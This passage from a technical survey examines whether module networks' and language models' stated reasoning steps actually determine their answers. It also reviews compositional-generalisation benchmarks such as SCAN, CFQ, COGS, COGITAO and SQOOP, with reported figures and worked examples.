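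Annotated boxes show whether the steps are right, but not whether they help a person understand the system. To test this, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the steps of Stack-NMN, which mixes named modules, and MAC, which repeats one unnamed cell. In one test, the workers saw 200 examples from each model, including its answers, and rated how clear the steps were from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the other, they had to predict from the steps whether the model's answer was right, without seeing it. This test used 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones from each model, so guessing would score 50%.

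| Model | Clarity | Successes and failures predicted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, with expert layouts | 3.47 | 54.5% | 47.6–61.4% |
| Stack-NMN, without | 3.33 | 62.5% | 55.8–69.2% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% | 49.6–63.4% |

The ratings clearly favour Stack-NMN, although part of the difference may come from length, since MAC always shows 12 steps and Stack-NMN usually shows fewer. The prediction results are much less decisive. Hu and colleagues concluded that people could predict their model's successes and failures better, but the confidence intervals overlap heavily. The version without expert layouts beat MAC by 6 points, and with 200 examples per model the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −4 to +16 points. Its 8-point lead over the version with expert layouts could also be due to chance. The study would have needed roughly a thousand examples per model to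 have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points. It does establish that people did better than guessing with one of the three models.

The model with the clearest steps also had the lowest prediction score. Hu and colleagues suspect that it had learned to imitate the expert layouts while reaching its answers in some other way. The data can't confirm this, but a clarity rating would mislead in such a case, because it records whether readers can make sense of the steps, which they can do even when the steps had no effect on the answer.

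### What later studies of readers found

Most later studies also found that explanations that look helpful do little to improve people's predictions of a network's behaviour, though they tested heatmaps and written reasoning rather than named modules. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had 280 people predict how a network would answer questions about photographs. Participants given no help correctly predicted its successes and failures 62.7% of the time. Others, who had seen 50 examples with immediate feedback on what the network had done, scored about 13 percentage points higher. Heatmaps and displays of the network's confidence made no significant difference, with or without the feedback. While trying out the task, the researchers noticed that they easily saw patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

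People seem to judge a heatmap by whether it is in a sensible place. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) reports that users expected a correct answer when the attention was on the relevant part of the picture. Their predictions were right 57.18% of the time without the heatmaps and 56.87% with them. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas ran a randomised trial in which people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help. The model's predictions made people more accurate, but heatmaps, including randomly generated ones, had no significant effect on their accuracy or trust. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people could edit the text and watch the model's output change, but explanations didn't help them predict even a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word.

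There are exceptions. *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that explanations helped people anticipate when the system would be wrong. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) found that people understood a coding agent's actions and located errors better with an improved display of the same logs. Such logs record commands that actually ran, so a better display can only make true information easier to find.

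Written reasoning has the further problem that it can persuade. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to difficult science and maths problems that they couldn't check themselves. Half of the answers were wrong. The rates for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy figures they report:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
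|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Arguments for and against were the only format that clearly made people accept fewer wrong answers, though with 25 people in each group the smaller differences could be chance. Most of the extra answers that people accepted with the full reasoning were right, so it did better than Palod and colleagues suggest when they summarise it as persuasive but uninformative.

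People are also poor at seeing which parts of the reasoning mattered. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) deleted one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model generate a later sentence again. They asked 80 people to choose, from four earlier sentences, the one whose deletion had changed the later sentence. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a problem about a runner, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that gave the distance had no effect, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. This is a harsh test, because the model could still get the distance from the question. But a reader who assumes the later sentence depended on the earlier mention of the distance has misunderstood how the model produced the text.

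### Changing a step to see whether the answer follows

An intervention test does not rely on a reader's judgement. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write out intermediate steps and then give an answer. They chose tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the steps, so every change to a step implies one correct new answer. In a chemistry grading task, for example, the model ticks items on a list and adds up their points. In an invented case, the ticked items are worth 2 and 3 points, so the grade is 5. Removing the tick from the 3-point item should change the grade to 2.

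The researchers either corrected a mistake in the model's steps or introduced one, and then asked for the answer again. They computed two scores:

F_ID = the share of cases in which the original answer follows from the original steps

F_Strong = the share in which that is true and the new answer also follows from the edited steps

The difference between the two shows how often the agreement breaks once someone edits the steps. It averaged about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. These are the results for the two largest models:

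| Task | Edited step | Llama-3.1 70B, F_ID → F_Strong | Qwen3-235B, F_ID → F_Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Ticks on a marking list | 70% → 64% | 83% → 70% |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 81% → 59% | 45% → 10% |
| Checking statements against a table | A database query | 47% → 35% | 66% → 56% |
| Predicting a program's output | The value of a variable | 60% → 43% | 74% → 16% |

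The larger model did worst where it could most easily do without the steps. A model that is good at reading code can work out a program's output from the code itself, and the edited variable then makes no difference. Its answer may well be correct for the original code, but a person can't rely on the written steps to see where the answer came from or to change it.

Edits that introduced a mistake generally had more effect than corrections. This is a problem for a doctor who wants to fix an error on a diagnostic checklist and have the diagnosis change. Telling the models to prioritise the edited steps above everything else did not help consistently. Training Qwen-3 8B to prefer answers that followed the edits raised F_Strong from 52% to 73% on the grading task. On the claims task, F_Strong fell from 31% to 29%, while accuracy rose from 63% to 92%.

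Letting fixed code compute the answer from the steps worked much better. The difference between the two scores fell below 3 points in most of the model and task combinations that Somov and colleagues tested. The model then only has to copy its steps into the call, and it can't substitute its own answer. Systems with a separate executor work this way, and the result is good evidence for that design. The models were of moderate size and did not use their built-in reasoning modes, so stronger current models may follow edits more reliably without the fixed code.

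### Testing whether a model uses what it looks at

Some vision-language models can ask for an enlarged piece of the picture before they answer. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, replaced every requested piece with one of the same shape from a random place in the same picture. On a benchmark called V\*, which tests the perception of small details, the effects differed enormously:

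| Model | Accuracy with the requested pieces | Accuracy with random pieces | Runs with random pieces that hit the call limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

In most DeepEyes runs, the enlarged piece can't have been the reason for the correct answer, though a person reading the log would naturally think it was, because the log shows the model zooming in on the relevant object before answering. The large falls in accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B and Mini-o3 are harder to interpret, because these models often detected that the piece was wrong and kept making calls for others until they had none left. When Wang and colleagues made them answer at that point, accuracy partly recovered but remained well below normal.

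To measure the effect of a single piece, they took the probability of the right answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, which gives a margin *g*. They measured the margin after the real piece and after a random one, keeping everything before it the same:

visual evidence gain = g(real piece) − g(random piece)

Suppose, as an invented example, that the margin is 0.2 before the call, 0.7 after the real piece and 0.5 after a random one. The gain is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and the other 0.3 of the increase came from making the call, whatever the picture showed. For DeepEyes, the margin rose by an average of 0.412 with real pieces and 0.359 with random ones, so only 0.053 of the increase came from what the real pieces showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the increases were 0.200 and 0.001.

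When the margin was already close to 1 before the call, the call could add little, so a gain near zero is expected. The margin was already that high in 64% of Qwen3-VL-8B's calls. Those calls were unnecessary, but they don't show that the model fails to use pictures when it needs them. Wang and colleagues tested only zooming, and only on open models.

Other tests also found that the visual parts of an explanation often matter little. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) changed the text and the images in models' reasoning separately, and found that changing the images had little effect on the answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) instead removed an object from the original picture. In their reasoning, the eight models tested sometimes left out an object whose removal changed the prediction a lot, and sometimes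 mentioned one whose removal hardly changed it.

If changing a step leaves the answer the same, that doesn't prove the step played no part. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing one important step had little effect because the model could recover the answer from the others. Written reasoning often contains the same fact several times, so a fair test may have to change every copy at once. Module programs have less of this problem because each result usually appears in one place. But if a later module also receives the image, as the flexible `count` does, it can recover the answer from the image even when an earlier module's output has been edited.

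### A checklist

For a system that presents its answer as a series of steps, these checks go from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. List every route from the input to the answer. If a late module receives the whole image or question, or a second network contributes to the answer, treat the steps as optional until a test shows otherwise.
2. Supply correct programs and test the modules on them. Test the part that writes the programs separately.
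3. Have people mark the expected output of each step on a few hundred examples, including some that the system answers correctly. Score each module separately and work out the best score that the object detector allows.
4. Where a module scores badly, change something in the input that should affect only a different step, such as the colour of a dog. If the module's output changes, it is doing work that belongs elsewhere. If not, it may just be bad at its own job.
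5. Replace an intermediate output with another valid one and work out beforehand what the answer should become. Try corrections as well as mistakes, and count runs that end without an answer separately.
6. If the answer stays the same, check whether the system had already settled on it and whether the same information was available from another step.
7. Have people predict the system's answers or failures on new examples, and compare them with people who see no steps. Ask for clarity ratings too, but report them separately, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) does, and decide on the number of examples from the smallest difference that would matter.

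## Building tests of new combinations

Anyone who builds a test of compositional generalisation has to decide what counts as a part and how new a combination must be. They also have to check that a learner could work out the right answers from the training examples.

### SCAN and the held-out verb

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times. The grammar produces 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has exactly one correct sequence, built from 6 possible actions. The translation rules are short. For example, "x twice" means doing x two times, and "x after y" means doing y and then x.

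Lake and Baroni divided these commands into training and test examples in several ways. They tried 180 designs of recurrent network on each split, and these are the best scores, published in 2018:

| Split | Training examples | Test examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of the commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
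| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last split, the network is trained on "run", "run twice" and "jump", and then tested on "jump twice". Almost every network failed completely. "Turn left" was much easier because its action, LTURN, also occurs in the answers to other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump" by itself. The network had not learned that jumping is the same kind of thing as running. Its vector for "run" was close to the one for "look", with a cosine of 0.73, but the closest vector to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15.

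The random split tests new combinations only weakly, even though none of its test commands occur in training. Most SCAN commands consist of two shorter ones joined by "and" or "after". Even when Lake and Baroni trained a network on only 2% of the commands, every half of a test command had occurred in training, on average eight times, so the network only had to join familiar halves. It got 54% of the test commands right when trained on 2% of the commands and 93% when trained on 4%.

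In the length split, networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

Small transformers trained from scratch still fail on "jump" if the training data resemble the original SCAN data. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) made 120 variants of SCAN. Accuracy on "jump" was around 0–3% with only the usual few verbs in training, but reached 93% in one variant with 90 invented verbs such as "pbexl". There seem to be no published SCAN scores for the leading language models of 2025 and 2026. Such scores would mean little, because training data that cover much of the internet include "jump twice" and thousands of similar phrases. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard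 (2026) consider SCAN and similar datasets a poor fit for pretrained models for this reason.

### CFQ and the measurement of novelty

Holding out a verb tests only one kind of novelty, which the designer picks by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues wanted to measure how new the combinations in any test are. For *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), they generated CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a dataset of 239,357 questions such as "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?" The network has to translate each question into a query that finds the answer in Freebase, a large database of facts.

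Because rules generate every question, Keysers and colleagues know how each one was built. They call the rules *atoms* and the combinations of rules *compounds*. A good split keeps the atoms similar in training and test while making the compounds as different as possible. For example, a network could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test could ask "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Each verb, name and question pattern occurs equally often in training and test, but in the test each verb appears in the other question pattern.

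The same formula measures the difference, or *divergence*, for atoms and for compounds:

D = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

pₖ is the share of item *k* in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms, which treats the two sets equally. They set it to 0.1 for compounds, because whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs.

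Suppose, as an invented example, that there are only two compounds, "the editor's spouse" and "the spouse's editor". Both use the same atoms, so the atom divergence is always 0. In the test set, 10% of the questions contain the first compound and 90% the second. If the training set has the opposite shares, then

D = 1 − (0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) = 1 − (0.125 + 0.722) = 0.153

The table shows what happens as the second compound gets rarer in training, and what the result would be with the other value of α:

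| Share of "the spouse's editor" in training | Divergence, α = 0.1 | Divergence, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.68 |

With α at 0.1, the divergence stays fairly low when the compound is rare in training, but jumps when it is absent. The real calculation covers far more compounds, and Keysers and colleagues give less weight to those that nearly always occur inside the same larger compound.

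They then searched for splits with the highest possible compound divergence and an atom divergence of at most 0.02. These are called *maximum compound divergence* (MCD) splits. Older ways of splitting the same questions look strict but change much less:

| Split of CFQ | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Test questions follow new patterns | 0.000 | 0.005 |
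| Test questions are longer | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Test queries are longer | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| MCD (three splits) | 0.020 | 0.694–0.713 |

A split in which no test pattern occurs in training has almost the same compound divergence as a random split, although one might expect it to be harder. Keysers and colleagues tried three kinds of network, and all of them failed on the MCD splits, with accuracy falling steadily as compound divergence rose. *-CFQ* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the same was true of networks designed for compositional generalisation.

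*Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extended the method to datasets not generated by rules. The extended method requires every atom to appear at least once in training, then swaps examples between the training and test sets as long as this increases compound divergence. The resulting tests can be much harder than those that only hold out question templates.

Recent scores for leading models on CFQ are as hard to find as those for SCAN. The questions and their queries have been public since 2019, so a current model's training data may include the held-out compounds and even the test questions themselves.

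### COGS, gSCAN and CLEVR-CoGenT

In COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a network has to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Its *lexical* tests put a familiar word in a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject in training, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog." Its *structural* tests put a whole type of phrase in a new position. Training sentences have prepositional phrases only in the object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate", and a test item is "The pizza in the oven burned." Small transformers score close to 100% on many of the lexical tests, but on this structural test Moisio and colleagues (2026) got 0.0% with the original training data. Pretrained language models have no trouble with it, according to work by Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) that Moisio and colleagues discuss, but their pretraining data already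 contained a great many sentences with a prepositional phrase in the subject.

gSCAN (Ruis and colleagues, 2020) adds a small grid world to SCAN, so that the right actions depend on where things are. In one test, the network has to walk to a red square after training in which it walked to other red things and other squares but never to a red square. A model pretrained on pictures has certainly met red squares, though perhaps not in this format. As with SCAN, there seem to be no comparable scores for the leading models of 2026. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, point out that once the network has identified the target, the route usually follows directly from the grid. The test is therefore mostly about connecting words to objects.

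CLEVR-CoGenT is the version of CLEVR in which Yi and colleagues' network learned to recognise shape by colour. In training, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan, and spheres can be any colour. The test swaps the colours of the cubes and cylinders, so a question about an image of a red cube might be "What shape is the red thing?" Four colours each for cubes and cylinders may be too few. Moisio and colleagues cite del Rio and colleagues (2025), who found that models generalise better to new combinations of attributes when CLEVR's objects come in more colours. The swap doesn't test pretrained vision-language models on new combinations, because they will have seen red cubes before. Their high scores on ordinary CLEVR don't show how they would do on a combination they had never seen.

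### Whether the training data settle the answer

The COGS training data contain prepositional phrases in objects but never in subjects. A rule that allows such phrases in any noun phrase fits these data as well as one that allows them only in objects. The test treats the first rule as correct, but nothing in the training data favours it. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts argue that this test is therefore not well-posed.

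Their argument builds on a standard of fairness from *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019), which requires the training data to support the generalisation being tested. The paper defines this precisely using a simple learner that works out a sentence's meaning step by step and memorises every input that each step receives. A test is fair if training has shown this learner every kind of input it will need. COGS's hedgehog test is fair by this standard, because "the hedgehog" has the same logical form as "the cat", and the learner has seen plenty of such phrases as objects. The test with "the pizza in the oven" is unfair, because that phrase has a different logical form, which the learner has never seen as a subject.

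Moisio and colleagues think this standard is too strict. People easily understand sentences whose subject has a structure they have never met before, they argue, so one can reasonably ask the same of a network. They also tried to show that the data can support the right rule without containing any examples of it. They kept the test the same and added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data, a few at a time:

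| Training data (each row includes those above) | Accuracy on "The pizza in the oven burned" |
|---|---|
| "A cat on a mat" as object only | 1.7% |
| "A dog eating a bone" as subject | 6.2% |
| The same kind of phrase as object | 16.8% |
| Adjectives | 26.0% |
| Relative clauses, such as "a mouse that walked" | 55.4% |
| Plurals | 69.3% |
| More verb tenses | 73.3% |
| Two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

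No training set contained a prepositional phrase in a subject. The amount of data doesn't explain the rise either, because the first row already has 60% more examples than the original dataset. When many kinds of noun phrase can be either subject or object, that is evidence that the remaining kind can be too. Verb tenses provide no such evidence, and adding them made little difference. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 points, but the overall rise is far larger.

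This experiment partly supports both sides. Jabbar and colleagues seem right that the original COGS data contain too little evidence for the rule, so a score of 0% is weak evidence about what transformers can learn. But a fair test doesn't have to meet Geiger and colleagues' standard of showing the network every kind of input in every role. People who pass such tests easily have encountered varied sentences all their lives, so they are a poor comparison for a network trained only on COGS.

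The same question applies to SCAN. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3% with 8 added commands and to 88.4% with 32, whereas a system that had learned the rules would need only one or two.

### Scores that depend on other things

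Models can pass some tests without much composition. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. One reason, as Moisio and colleagues summarise it, is that each action in a SCAN answer depends little on the other actions, whereas the words in an ordinary sentence depend on one another. Simple models can exploit this. The paper introduces NACS, which reverses the task so that the network reads the actions and writes the command. It reports that models that do well on SCAN don't necessarily do well on NACS, even though both tasks use the same rules.

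Scores also depend on the format's details. In COGS, each object in a formula is numbered by its word's position in the sentence. Prepositional phrases never occur in the subjects of training sentences, so they never appear with low numbers, and a network can learn this pattern instead of the grammar. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) broke the pattern without changing any meanings by adding filler words such as "um" and changing the word order in some sentences. Accuracy on the structural test rose from 0% to 20.5%. Two other structural tests in COGS are practically impossible for these networks because the correct answers contain numbered variables that never occur in training.

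Sun and colleagues (2023) compared several benchmarks of compositional generalisation and found that they rank models in different orders, which shouldn't happen if they all measure the same ability. Moisio and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some of the benchmarks don't measure what they are meant to. A researcher who reports that a new design is better at composition may therefore have shown only that it does better on one dataset.

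CFQ's measure of novelty, compound divergence, has a related problem. In Moisio and colleagues' variants of SCAN, transformers did better as the compounds in training and test diverged more, with average correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. Keysers and colleagues found the opposite. Both results are possible because divergence can rise when the training set becomes more varied. Suppose a test consists of a single compound that makes up half of the training set. The divergence is 1 − 0.5^0.1, or 0.07. If the designer adds many new kinds of phrase to the training set and the compound's share falls to a tenth, the divergence rises to 0.21, even though the test is the same and the network has more varied examples to learn from. Compound divergence is still useful for comparing ways of splitting one fixed dataset, as Keysers and colleagues did, but it isn't a general measure of difficulty.

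### What the tasks leave out

Qi and colleagues criticise the tasks used in these tests. In SCAN and COGS, the input already spells out the composition, so the network only has to follow it. For example, the SCAN command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" specifies the actions and their order. The parts also hardly affect one another, since "walk" means the same thing after "jump" as before it. Many tests mainly measure whether a network can handle longer sequences than it trained on, which is only one kind of new combination.

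In their own task, TranSGrid, a network gets two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must find a series of moves that turns the first into the second. A move shifts or swaps whole rows or columns, or rotates a block of four cells. The moves interfere with one another. If you shift a row left, shift a column up, and then undo the two shifts in the same order, all but three cells end up where they started, so it is hard to tell from the final board which moves were made. A program checks each answer by carrying out the moves, and accepts any series that produces the second board.

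Qi and colleagues trained seven transformers on 30 million examples with up to nine moves. The largest solved 79.6% of an ordinary test set of unseen examples. On examples chosen to contain many interfering moves, it solved 55.3%, and only 15.8% of those with nine to twelve moves. The gap appeared even at lengths seen in training. Accuracy returned to about the level of the ordinary test when Qi and colleagues limited the interference between moves, and also when they gave the network all but the last move.

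These results show that the two features make the task harder, but it is less clear that they make it a better test of composition. Finding a hidden series of moves is a search problem, and a network could apply every move and every combination correctly but still be bad at searching. Some of the drop may also come from how often such interfering moves occur in the training examples. Qi and colleagues didn't test any pretrained models, so TranSGrid doesn't yet provide evidence about those.

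### Generating new tasks on demand

One way to avoid familiar combinations is to generate so many that no model can have seen them all. *COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) does this with coloured objects on a grid. Its generator has 28 basic transformations, such as moving an object up by one cell, rotating it or filling its holes. It can apply any of them in any order, which gives 28⁵, or about 17 million, possible sequences of five. The designer chooses which sequences go into training and can also vary the grid size and the number and shapes of the objects.

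In one test, a network trains on single transformations and some pairs of them, and then has to apply a pair it hasn't seen. For example, it might train on "rotate" and "move up" separately and in pairs with other transformations, and then have to rotate an object and move it up. A code in the input lists the transformations in order. The answer counts as right only if every cell of the output is correct.

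Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four kinds of transformer from scratch and also tested existing language models on the task, giving each five worked examples in its prompt. One version of the prompt named the transformations, and the other used codes such as "t1", whose meaning the model had to infer from the examples.

| Model | Pairs it had seen | New pairs | New, longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
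| Best network trained from scratch on seen pairs | 81.0% | 0.1% | 7.2% |
| OpenAI o3, names | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| OpenAI o3, codes | 26% | 16% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, names | 78% | 28% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, codes | 56% | 36% | 30% |

The trained networks failed almost completely on new pairs, although they easily learned individual transformations in separate tests. They often applied a transformation from training instead of the one requested, such as moving an object right when the code specified up. More training examples didn't help. Moisio and colleagues' results suggest that a greater variety of transformations or sequences might help, because more examples of the same few sequences add no evidence that the parts can be swapped.

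For the language models, "seen" only means that the prompt contained an example of the same pair. Nobody outside the companies knows what was in their training data, and Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues say that this rules out the controlled test they designed the generator for. Rotating a shape and moving it is hardly new to a model trained on text about geometry. The drop for new pairs therefore shows how much Gemini 3 Pro gained from an example of the exact pair, but doesn't show how it handles combinations absent from its training data. Each percentage also comes from only 50 prompts, each tried once. With named transformations, Gemini did better on longer sequences than on new pairs, so the number of steps can't be the main difficulty. Newer models may well do better.

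### Asking for the rules

A high score on any of these tests shows how a model behaves, not how it reaches its answers. In Lake and Baroni's results for "turn left", one network got 90.0% right, but its mistakes suggest that it hadn't fully learned how the phrase combines with others. In a typical run, all 45 mistakes were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", and it is hard to imagine a person who understood only the first. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a similar finding for convolutional networks, which did better on SCAN than recurrent ones but made such unsystematic errors that they can't have fully learned any of the rules.

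A low score is also poor evidence of how a model reaches its answers. Dhar and colleagues tested language models on questions about adjectives and nouns, such as whether a runner who sets a new record has set a record. They also trained simple classifiers to read the answer from the models' internal activity. The classifiers did better than chance in every model and about equally well across versions, while the models' own answers varied widely. On one task, the score of a small Llama 2 model fell from 78.0 to 18.0 after it was trained to follow instructions. The information was present in both versions, but the classifiers can't show whether either version used it. The models tested are also small and old, with at most 14 billion parameters.

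*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes asking the model to state the rules. The task turns a string of four letters into a 4-by-4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and determines four cells of the grid. The model is given all 16 possible strings with their grids and has to write a Python program that produces the grids. Because no combinations are held out, the test doesn't rely on combinations that the model might have already seen.

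Two programs can both be right and still differ completely in how much structure they capture. One program lists what each value of each letter does to its four cells. That takes 8 entries of 5 items each, 40 in total. Another just lists the 16 strings with their full grids, which takes 16 entries of 20 items, or 320. Xu and colleagues count the items, *L*, add 20 for each grid the program gets wrong, and compute

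C = 100 × (320 − L) / (320 − 40)

with scores outside the range from 0 to 100 moved to the nearest end. For example, a program with 60 items and two wrong grids has an L of 100 and scores 79. These are average results for three of the models. In the easier version, each letter determines one row of the grid, and in the harder one, it determines four cells in random places:

| Model | Rows: items | Rows: wrong grids | Rows: score | Random: items | Random: wrong grids | Random: score |
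|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 46.7 | 0.3 | 95.7 | 318.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45.8 | 0.7 | 92.9 | 292.0 | 0.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 46.7 | 15.7 | 0.0 | 111.3 | 15.9 | 0.0 |

When the cells were in random places, o3-mini's programs produced almost every grid correctly, so it would have scored nearly full marks on a test of the output alone. But the programs were little more than copies of the data, like Goodale and Mascarenhas's table of four sentences. GPT-4o wrote compact rules, but they were nearly always wrong.

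Xu and colleagues tested only models from early 2025 or before, and current ones may find the rule even in the harder version. The method also works only for tasks small enough to show in full. And a model that can state a rule doesn't necessarily use it when it answers directly, just as written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer. We can be sure the model's answers follow the stated rule only if the program itself produces them.

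## Whether built-in modules help with new combinations

The main reason to expect module networks to handle new combinations is that if `find` and `count` each work correctly, they should also work together in a program that never occurred in training. But Subramanian and colleagues' networks with more faithful modules did no better on unfamiliar image programs. Other researchers have tested the claim more directly by changing how the modules connect, what they pass to each other and how many there are.

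### Pairs of objects

Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues built a dataset called SQOOP for *Systematic Generalization* (2018). Each picture contains five letters and digits in random places, and each question asks whether one character is left of, right of, above or below another, as in "Is A left of B?" With 36 characters and four relations, there are 36 × 35 × 4 = 5,040 questions. Both characters in the question are always in the picture. When the answer is "no", A is still left of something else and something else is left of B, so a network can't answer by finding only A or only B.

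The researchers varied the number of partners that each character has in training. If each character has one partner, the training questions about A might all pair it with B, and the test then pairs A with the other 34 characters. This leaves 144 distinct questions for training and 4,896 for the test. Every training set has a million examples, so reducing the number of partners reduces the variety of questions but not the amount of data.

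Their module networks have three modules, one for each word of the question, and differ in how these connect:

- In the *tree*, the modules for A and B each receive the picture, and the module for "left of" receives both results.
- In the *chain*, A's module receives the picture, B's module receives only the output of A's, and the module for "left of" receives only the output of B's.

With one partner, the tree answered almost every test question correctly. MAC, which repeats a single general-purpose cell, scored 86.3%, and FiLM, a monolithic network in which the question rescales the image features, scored 65.3%. Both scored above 99% when training covered all the pairs. The chain has the same modules as the tree, but it did barely better than guessing with one partner and still failed with 18. It easily learned the questions when training included all of them.

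A likely reason is that A's module can discard whatever its training questions don't require. If A appears only with B in training, the module can pass on only the positions of A and B. The network then fails on a question about A and C because the module has discarded C's position. When Bahdanau and colleagues also gave every module in the chain the picture, the chain's accuracy rose to about the level of MAC and FiLM. Modules alone were therefore not enough, since a badly connected module network did worse than a monolithic one.

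### When training has to find the arrangement

The researchers had chosen the tree because they knew the task. They also tried letting training choose between the tree and the chain, starting from different probabilities of the tree. The table shows test accuracy for modules that have their own weights for each word and for modules that share most of their weights:

| Starting probability of the tree | Own weights, 1 partner | Shared weights, 1 partner | Own weights, 18 partners | Shared weights, 18 partners |
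|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68.1% | 52.5% | 96.0% | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

When the tree started with a probability of 0.1 and each character had one partner, training moved further towards the chain. The chain can also fit the training questions, so the error differs little between the two. A starting probability of 0.1 is also high for a realistic task, which has a huge number of possible arrangements.

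Another experiment fixed the tree but let training decide which words each module uses. This network scored 72.8% with one partner, worse than MAC. With two partners, it was almost perfect in nine of ten runs, while MAC succeeded in only one. When the connections were already right, a little more variety in the questions was enough for training to assign the words properly.

### Familiar phrases in new questions

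Every SQOOP question needs the same program, so the dataset can't show what happens when the program itself is new. Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues tested this in *CLOSURE* (2019) with networks trained on CLEVR. CLEVR's questions use phrases such as "the same size as the ball" only in certain positions. CLOSURE puts these phrases in seven new positions and keeps the same kind of pictures.

The table gives a simplified example of each test. The "tensor" modules are Johnson and colleagues' generic ones, which pass blocks of 128 grids to each other. NS-VQA runs its programs with fixed Python functions. The averages are calculated from the other rows.

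| New question | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor modules, correct program | Vector modules, own program | Vector modules, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cube the same size as the thing left of the ball? | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 98.5% |
| Is there a cube behind the thing the same size as the ball? | 76.8% | 97.3% | 79.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% |
| Does the cube the same size as the ball match the cylinder's colour? | 65.3% | 96.1% | 90.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
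| The same, with "the thing left of the cylinder" | 66.2% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 94.4% | 98.4% |
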